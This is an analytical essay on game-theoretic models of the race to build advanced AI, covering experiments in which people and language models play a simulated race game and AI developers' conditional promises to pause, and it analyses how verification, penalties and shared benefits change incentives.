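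Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger claim, that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect at all on the decision to race. Suppose that an AI has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, that deploying it costs I, and that the first side to deploy it takes the whole prize. The two sides can then expect:

- Leader: (1 − q)V − qD − I
- Follower: −qD

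The term qD appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/(1 − q), however large D is. If q is 0.2, I is 20 and D is 400, this threshold is 25, but deploying the AI has a positive expected value only if V is above 125. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". At a V of 100, the leader expects to lose 20 and the follower expects to lose 80, so each side wants to go first. Doubling D to 800 widens the suicide region by raising its upper limit to 225, while the lower limit stays at 25.

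A large D can even encourage racing if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. If a player puts the risk at 20% for its own AI and 30% for its rival's, deploying first reduces the expected damage by 0.1 × 400 = 40. This is more than the 20 it costs to deploy, so it would want to go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

D cancels only because Tan assumes that somebody will deploy the AI anyway. Tan therefore compares racing with pausing only against a rival that races, which is P − S in the usual notation. D would not cancel from T − R, because there is no catastrophe if both sides pause.

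One change to the invented example shows both effects. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 0.05 whether one side races or both do. P − S is then 38 whatever the size of D, while T − R is still 35.5 − 0.05D. A large enough D can stop either side from starting a race, but it can't give either side a reason to leave a race that the other will continue.

Tan recommends making developers liable for damage or making them share the prize. With the numbers above, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets about 44% of the prize. Sharing reduces the difference between winning and losing, so nobody has to agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

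### Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found, like Armstrong and colleagues, that more competitors make a race more dangerous. When an industry's resources are split among more companies, each spends a larger share on speed. Polborn (2025) had found the opposite in an earlier model, where adding players made everyone less reckless. In that model, all players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible in equilibrium.

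Such disagreements arise partly because models differ on whether a new competitor adds danger of its own. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) shows that if adding companies doesn't change the total danger at a given speed, each company races harder. If every new company brings its own danger, each company may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

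Gan's model also separates two reasons for racing. Companies compete for the prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates, since a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' profits. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

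Removing the contest but keeping the shared danger closes more than 90% of this gap in risk. That figure depends on which motive Gan removes first, because the two motives reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%.

These percentages don't measure how much real companies care about winning. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. This method attributes to the contest any speed that the other motives in the model can't explain. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and a different scenario would change the results.

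### When can danger stop a race?

In several models, rival countries can agree to slow down if they fear a catastrophe enough. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated strategy. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but makes the resulting AGI riskier. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived loss from accelerating, both countries tend to accelerate. When the loss is larger, both can keep to the normal strategy without being tempted away, although they may still race if they don't trust each other. Which case applies depends on the ratio of the advantage to the loss, so doubling both changes nothing.

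Tan argues that this model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas his own describes a race already under way. The two results are therefore compatible, as the example with a constant 5% danger shows. The remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns whether the United States and China, if they have already started racing, can still return to a situation in which each expects the other to slow down.

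Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, measure the cost of losing control relative to a safe victory, which they set at 1. Two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make their AI as safe as possible. Pausing slows a state down but doesn't take it out of the race. Depending on the cost of a catastrophe and on how far ahead one state is, the model produces four situations:

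- Both states race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma and is most common when they are almost level.
- Both states pause, whatever the other does.
- Each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- The leader pauses, and the state that is behind races to overtake it.

The last situation can't occur in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, because both players face the same payoffs. A single value of g may therefore describe a race badly if the leader has a good chance of winning safely and the follower can only hope to win by taking risks. Roussel and colleagues also found that states are more willing to pause when winning brings less of an advantage and when they are less sure that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is possible.

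*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

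Repeated play supports cooperation in laboratory games, but it doesn't help here because a weapon that settles the contest also ends the game, leaving no later round in which to punish the side that used it. Wonder weapons raise T and lower S, while risks that build up over time mainly lower P.

Some models compare the value of winning with that of an agreement rather than a catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) values a working agreement at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose that losing the race is also worth 0 and that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other side detects a violation quickly, the violator might have only a 50% chance of winning, so it would gain from breaking the agreement only if winning were worth more than 2.2 times as much as the agreement. If slow detection raised the chance of winning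 to 90%, that threshold would fall to 1.2 times.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a fixed pace. The danger starts when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies can keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria, so the same payoffs can lead to either.

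The results of this model depend on the yearly risk relative to the yearly growth in profits. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both companies race and by 10% when they keep pace with safety. Pacing then gives both companies more if racing carries an average risk of more than about 10% a year. This is the condition for R to exceed P, and it is the same for companies earning $1 million or $1 billion. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

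### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Some opponents of a pause in AI development argue that each side will race whatever the other does. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any treaty would be unstable because a country could too easily break away and gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because countries can build them without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. Ash concluded that a country would have reason to hold back only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

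*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* replies with a simple model. If neither side builds a superintelligence, nothing happens and both get 0. If one side builds it safely, that side gains V and the other loses V. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Whoever wins has a probability q of losing control, which costs both sides D. The payoffs are:

- T = (1 − q)V − qD
- R = 0
- P = −qD
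- S = −(1 − q)V − qD

T is higher than R only if q is below V/(V + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, each side wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

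The post treats a stag hunt as a situation in which an agreement is feasible and the hard part is verification and assurance. The assurance each side needs can be calculated from the model. In a stag hunt, a side should pause if it thinks the probability that the other will pause is at least (1 − q)V/(qD). The table uses V = 100 and D = 900.

| Chance of losing control | T | R | P | S | Confidence needed to pause |
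|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0 | −45 | −140 | Racing is always better |
| 15% | −50 | 0 | −135 | −220 | 63% |
| 20% | −100 | 0 | −180 | −260 | 44% |

At a 15% risk, a pause can be stable, but a side that thinks the other is 50% likely to pause should still race. At those odds, pausing is better only if the risk is above about 18%. So critics of a pause could be wrong that the race is a prisoner's dilemma but right that both sides will race.

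The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because in this model a side that races can't lose to a rival that pauses. But a worse loss does increase how much trust is needed. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a side facing a 15% risk must be 77% confident that its rival will pause, instead of 63%. Aschenbrenner's fear of being left behind is therefore a good reason to want strong verification, even if it doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

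If losing is less bad than winning is good, a very small risk turns the game into a Deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause. If the loser loses 50, this happens when q is below 2.7%. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is also a Deadlock in each round and becomes a social dilemma only once enough risk has built up.

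Readers of the post questioned the ratio between D and V. One said that the winner might control the resources of a large part of the universe, which could make winning as good as doom is bad, or better. The same reader added that superintelligence might let individual leaders live almost forever instead of dying of old age. The author doubted that government leaders think this way but allowed that the heads of AI companies might. If they do, their threshold could be much closer to Ash's 50% than to 10%.

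Two assumptions have the opposite effect. The first is that nothing good happens if neither side builds a superintelligence. If both sides expected to develop it safely later and gain 50 each, the threshold would fall from 10% to 5%, because racing would put that future at risk. The second is that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The author notes that if the loser's AI could cause one too, pausing could be the only equilibrium when the risk is high. The second racer would then add to the danger, as in the original version of the invented example, where a large enough D makes pausing better whatever the rival does.

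The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma under some estimates but not others. Roussel and colleagues point out that two earlier papers, from 2024 and 2025, also described it as a problem of trust. None of these models can establish whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody has measured D/V for the decision-makers, and they may disagree about q.

### When would larger stakes matter by themselves?

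Multiplying V and D by the same number changes nothing in the post's model or in the invented example, but it matters in Tan's model if the cost of deployment stays the same. With a prize of 20, a D of 80, a 20% risk and a deployment cost of 20, leading is worth 4 less than following, because the expected prize is only 16. If V and D are ten times larger, the expected prize is 160, so leading is worth 140 more than following and both sides want to deploy first.

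Other models tie the size of the catastrophe to the size of the prize. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies lose only their future profits in a disaster, and Gan makes a similar assumption. Doubling the profitability of AI therefore doubles both what a company can gain and what it can lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to keep a safe pace if they also counted the harm to society.

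Outside the models, profits and D may well grow at different rates. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so its own D may have a ceiling while the expected profits from AI keep rising. But Roussel and colleagues cite surveys and public statements by experts as signs that people increasingly see a loss of control as a serious danger. Rising profits with a fixed D would make racing more attractive, and a rising D with fixed profits would make it less so, even though people would say in both cases that the stakes had gone up.

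## How do people and language models behave in an experimental AI race?

In an experimental AI race, people chose the faster, riskier option more than half the time. They chose it about as often when the risk could reach 90% as when it could reach 60%. Language models playing the same game chose it from 17% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Neither experiment isolates the effect of competition, because every participant had a rival and a prize to win.

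### The rules of the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and told them that each represented a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. The table shows the payoffs in the experimental currency.

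| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company with the most steps then won a prize of 100, worth £2, and companies that tied got 50 each.

At the end of the race, a winner that had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race, including the prize. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. Companies that tied faced the same risk, but a company that finished behind faced none and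 kept its earnings from the rounds.

Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

If Unsafe counts as defecting, the payoffs in each round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, and because P is higher than R, each round is a Deadlock, where both players do better if both defect than if both cooperate. The measures g and l don't have their usual meaning here because R − P is negative.

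The risk of a setback changes the payoffs for the race as a whole. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the expected payoffs when each player makes the same choice in every round. Two Safe players get 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each. Two Unsafe players get 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. The table applies their formulas to the three treatments and to a maximum risk of 30%, which they didn't test.

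| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

Mutual safety gives a higher payoff than mutual racing only if the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, so the 10% treatment isn't a dilemma. Above about 51%, always choosing Unsafe no longer does better than always choosing Safe against a rival that always chooses Safe. With these payoffs, none of the three treatments is a prisoner's dilemma.

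However, players can change their choice from round to round, which brings back the temptation to defect. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% risk and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the treatments, though the temptation is to choose Unsafe occasionally rather than in every round.

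### What people did

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, and the data make a difference of more than about 7 percentage points unlikely. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90%.

This is surprising, because the two treatments gave people quite different incentives. In a simplified model where successful strategies spread through a population, nearly everyone chooses Unsafe at 60% and nearly everyone chooses Safe at 90%. The model came close to the human data only after Fernández Domingos and Han added a lot of noise. One possible explanation is that the treatments felt more alike than their labels, because a winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time faced a 34% risk in one and a 50% risk in the other.

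They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. These choices didn't predict behaviour in the race, perhaps because choosing Safe was also a gamble, since a player who fell half a step behind could lose the whole prize.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment after seeing that people behaved differently from their original model. People in that treatment chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the 60% and 90% treatments. But South Africans made up 69% of the sample at 10%, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. In regressions that control for nationality and account for paired players influencing each other, the difference shrinks to about 4 to 6 points and is no longer significant. It's therefore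 unclear whether people responded to the level of risk at all.

The other findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han didn't plan in advance. The clearest is that people tended to copy their rival. If a player otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round raised it to about 70%. In a regression that gave each pair its own baseline, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later, though this was only marginally significant in some regressions.

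### Does falling behind make people take risks?

The paper's title suggests that players who are behind choose Unsafe more often, but the evidence is fragile. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, although the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level. The opposite result appears only in regressions that let the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round. The table converts the coefficients of the most detailed regression into percentage points, for a player with about a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe.

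| Choices in the previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −7 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −2 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +4 |
| Both Unsafe | +5 |

Being ahead is associated with more caution only among players who have just chosen Safe. This association is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression omits the player's first choice of the race (p = 0.113).

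A player's position also depends partly on their earlier choices. A player who favors Unsafe will usually get ahead and keep choosing it, which could hide a tendency to take risks when behind. The regressions control for each player's first and most recent choices, but not for the choices in between.

However, players who are behind could choose Unsafe purely for the money, without any fear of losing or any weight on relative standing (w = 0). Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up earns 1.4 more per round by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing. A player slightly behind has 100 to gain by overtaking.

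An experiment would have to vary competition to show whether it makes people less careful. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reports an experiment that did this with a different task. People predicted whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green, and could gather evidence first at a cost. When they learned nothing about their peers, those paid by rank gathered more evidence than those paid for their own score. When they saw both what their peers did and how well it worked, those paid by rank gathered less. In the AI race, everyone saw their rival's choices, earnings and progress, so its results may not apply to developers that keep their work secret.

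Brookins and colleagues also describe an investment experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler (2014) that comes closer to measuring w. People who were behind preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, and people who were ahead preferred the reverse, even when their pay didn't depend on rank. This suggests that some people care about their position for its own sake. Outside the laboratory, one study of mutual fund managers found that those who were behind halfway through the year took more risk, while another found that the leaders did.

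Falling behind can also make people give up. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) varied where each player started in a patent race. Players invested most when they were level, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. But in that game investing cost money, so a player with little chance of winning could save money by stopping. In the experimental AI race, moving faster paid more in every round, so nobody had a reason to slow down just because they were losing. Real developers face both situations, since computing power is expensive but skipping safety work saves money.

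### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the race against copies of themselves. Each model played ten races at each level of risk. In the first five rounds, the rate of choosing Unsafe was 17% for GPT-5 nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4 nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini Flash models. People chose it 56% of the time.

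The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

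The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate implies that it rarely chose Unsafe at 60% either.

A player that wanted the best result for both companies would behave this way, because 10% is the only one of the three risk levels at which two companies earn more by always racing. But so would a player following a simpler rule, such as accepting small risks and avoiding large ones. Testing the model at 20% could help separate these explanations, since the risk would still be fairly small but two Safe companies would earn more (59 each) than two Unsafe ones (54.4).

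People's behaviour varied far more than any single model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. All 11 appeared among the people, while every Claude Opus 5 run followed one of just two. Some of this difference is expected, because the human sample contains 340 different people, whereas each model's runs repeat the same model with the same instructions.

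Other experiments have found similar differences. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), none of 12 models cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%. They cooperated either much more than people or not at all. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that even when a group of models matches the average human cooperation rate, its members often differ less from one another than people do.

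Models that play Unsafe at similar rates may also be responding to different things. Pham and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the state of the race. The rival's previous choice carried about half of the predictive weight for people and Claude Sonnet 5, but 4% for GPT-5 nano. But the method predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance, so the weights are weak evidence of why people chose Unsafe.

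Instructions about risk affected the models' play much more than risk preference affected people's. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Unsafe play differed by only about 5 points between people who picked the safest gamble and those who picked the riskiest.

It isn't clear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5 7B, a small, older model that wasn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a choice would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Stronger models would probably do better, but we can't confirm that from their choices alone.

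### Races with more than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew.

Adding companies also changed the payoffs. The prize stayed at 100, so five companies that tied got only 20 each, while a company that broke the tie still won everything. The payoffs within each round changed too. For companies that make the same choice in every round, with a maximum risk of 60%, the payoffs work out as follows:

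| Companies | T | R | P | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 27.2 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 46.2 | 36.3 | 18.1 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 18.2 | 10.9 | 3.5 |

T is the payoff of a company that races while all the others choose Safe. The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma with three or more companies, and g is more than six times as high with five companies as with three. At this level of risk, the two models chose Unsafe only about 3 percentage points more often with five companies than with three. The models may not respond much to the ratio g, although ten races per group size are too few to rule out a modest effect.

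With no instructions about risk, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, which looks like a response to falling behind. When told to take more risks, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because companies that often choose Unsafe end up in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. Giving randomly chosen companies a head start would avoid this problem in both experiments.

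## What do payoff ratios imply for AI developers' promises to pause?

A company that promises to pause only if its rivals also pause is protected from being exploited, as long as it can quickly see what they are doing. Developers have made some such promises. But when OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September 2026, it cited accidents and dangerous abilities in its own models, not its rivals' actions.

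In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. A conditional promise to pause is one possible way out.

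### What a conditional promise changes

In the invented example of two developers competing for a prize of 100, T = 80.5, R = 50, P = 35 and S = 4.5. Each developer now has a third option, matching, which means it pauses as long as its rival pauses and races as soon as its rival races. For now, we assume that both can see each other's choices immediately. The table shows a developer's payoffs.

| Company's choice | Rival always pauses | Rival always races | Rival matches |
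|---|---|---|---|
| Always pause | 50 | 4.5 | 50 |
| Always race | 80.5 | 35 | 35 |
| Match | 50 | 35 | 50 |

Matching is never worse than always pausing. Against a racing rival, it yields a payoff of 35 instead of 4.5, which eliminates the company's 30.5 loss from being exploited.

A company's conditional promise to pause doesn't remove its own temptation to defect. If its rival has promised to pause whatever happens, the company can still earn 30.5 more by racing. The temptation disappears only if the rival would race in response, because racing would then bring the company 35 instead of 50. A conditional promise therefore removes the promiser's fear and the rival's temptation, so both companies have to make one to remove fear and temptation for both.

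Even sincere promises to pause if the other company does may achieve nothing when both companies are already racing, because each can keep its promise by carrying on until the other pauses. For a pause to begin, both must stop at the same time or one must stop first.

### Slow or unreliable verification

Now suppose that a company needs time to discover that its rival has broken the promise. Let d be the share of the race that passes before it responds, and assume that payoffs build up evenly over time. The company that secretly races gets T for that share and P for the rest, while the deceived company gets S and then P:

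- Payoff from breaking the promise: P + d(T − P)
- Payoff from being deceived: P − d(P − S)

A company gains by breaking the promise when d is greater than (R − P)/(T − P), which equals 1/(1 + g). In the example, this threshold is 33%, so if the race would last two years, the other company has to notice and respond within about eight months to prevent that gain.

A shorter delay removes the temptation, but a company may still worry that its rival never meant to pause. The last column shows how confident the company must be that its rival will keep the promise.

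| Share of the race before a response | Breaking the promise | Being deceived | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 35 | Almost none |
| 10% | 39.6 | 32.0 | 23% |
| 25% | 46.4 | 27.4 | 68% |
| 50% | 57.8 | 19.8 | Racing is always better |

Missed violations have the same effect as delay. If inspectors catch a violation immediately with probability v and otherwise never catch it, 1 − v takes the place of d, so they must catch at least 67% of violations. A 20% delay or an 80% detection rate is tolerable alone, but with both, a violator can expect to race unanswered for 36% of the time, which is enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile.

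Inspectors can also raise false alarms. If there is a 20% chance that a false alarm ends an honest pause at the start, a mutual pause is worth 47 instead of 50, and the longest tolerable delay falls from 33% to 26%. Inspectors who report every suspicion would deter violations better but would make the pause less valuable.

This all assumes that payoffs build up evenly over time. If a few weeks of secret work could decide the race, even a short delay would give the violator most of the temptation payoff, T.

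### Who pauses first?

A company that pauses first and cannot resume racing gets a payoff of 50 if its rival follows and 4.5 if it doesn't. Racing yields 35, so the company should pause first only if it is at least 67% confident that the rival will follow. If it can return to racing after a tenth of the race, 17% confidence is enough.

In Yamagishi and colleagues' sequential laboratory game, most second movers returned a first mover's cooperation when the stake was small, but they did so less often at higher stakes. Second movers in Gächter, Lee and Sefton's experiments also returned cooperation less often when they had more to gain from defecting. A company that pauses first should therefore not rely on its rivals' goodwill if they would gain a lot by overtaking it.

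Anthropic made something like a first move in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same day that OpenAI would match this, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

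This was a sensible way to start, because a company loses little by admitting evaluators even if no other company does, and their access makes later promises easier to check. But because so little was at risk, OpenAI's quick reply is weak evidence that either company would follow the other into a long and expensive pause.

### Which policies change which incentive?

Each policy mainly changes one payoff difference. Verification and a simultaneous start reduce the loss from being exploited, P − S. Penalties and licensing reduce the gain from defecting, T − R. Shared benefits, or clearer evidence of a common danger, increase the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P. The table shows the effect of a policy that changes a payoff in the example by 10.

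| Change | Possible policy | g | l | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.20 |
| S rises by 10 | Early warning that a rival is racing | 2.03 | 1.37 | 0.23 |
| T falls by 10 | Penalty for racing while others pause | 1.37 | 2.03 | 0.23 |
| R rises by 10 | Shared benefits for companies that pause together | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.33 |
| P falls by 10 | Clearer evidence that a mutual race is dangerous | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
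| T and P fall by 10 | Penalty for racing, whatever others do | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

Changing R or P has a larger effect than changing T or S by the same amount, because R and P each appear in two of the three differences. The most effective policy in the table is a penalty on every company that races. A penalty only on a company that races while the others pause leaves a mutual race as attractive as before.

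The experiments also support increasing R − P, though not decisively. When Charness and colleagues raised R, cooperation rose steeply, but this also reduced the temptation to defect. When Gächter and colleagues had each person play a single game, efficiency was the only payoff index that clearly mattered.

The evidence on temptation is mixed. In Gächter and colleagues' main studies, temptation had a clear effect only on people who could compare several games. Developers are probably more like those people, because they have watched the value of winning rise for years. Reducing P − S has the weakest support in one-shot games.

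Those experiments don't show that verification is the least useful policy. They changed how much an exploited player loses, whereas verification also lets players respond to each other, which makes the situation more like a repeated game. In repeated games, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found much more cooperation when cooperating was the safer choice. Penalties also have support beyond the payoff experiments, since sanctions explained about twice as much of the variation between studies as the K-index did in Jin and colleagues' meta-analysis. No experiment in this literature has compared verification, penalties and shared benefits at equal cost, so any ranking of the three is tentative.

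Companies may need a government's help to start a slowdown at the same time. Amodei wants an exemption from US antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that companies can coordinate a slowdown. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Amodei also proposed that countries agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself, arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. A smaller sacrifice reduces both the gain from defecting and the loss from being exploited. But in an experiment by Martínez-Martínez and Normann, people who chose how much to cooperate on a slider cooperated much less than people with only two options. A speed limit may reduce cooperation in the same way, since a company can exceed it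 slightly and deny it.

### What have developers promised?

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This promise didn't depend on what rivals did, so Anthropic could have ended up with the sucker's payoff, S, if they had kept racing.

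On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

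Anthropic's argument is partly about P − S, but it also implies that a careful company can make the world safer by staying in the race, in which case pausing alone would be bad for everybody. In the invented example, by contrast, a catastrophe is less likely when only one company races. Anthropic's argument could be true, but it is also a convenient belief for a company that profits from continuing. If several developers each think they are the careful one, none of them will pause.

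Anthropic's new policy contains two commitments to delay, both of which depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
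- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

A leading company can pause without much risk of being overtaken, so the first commitment requires Anthropic to give up some of its gain from defecting when its loss from being exploited is small. The second is a conditional promise, like matching. Neither applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that worries people most. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that gives rivals no assurance that it will.

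OpenAI's conditional clause starts from the opposite default. When it announced an update to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

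The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules matters when evidence is poor. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until a rival visibly lowers its own, much as tit-for-tat starts by cooperating. Anthropic's second commitment takes effect only once there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful. Two companies following Anthropic's rule could both be willing to delay and still race, because neither could adequately prove to the other that it was being careful. The danger with OpenAI's rule is that a violation goes unnoticed. However, OpenAI's clause covers safeguards, not pauses, and the word "may" leaves the decision to the company.

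Changing a promise also damages trust, which the payoff table leaves out. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. If rivals agree, they will be less confident that a promised pause will happen, and a company can't safely pause unless it is confident that its rivals will too.

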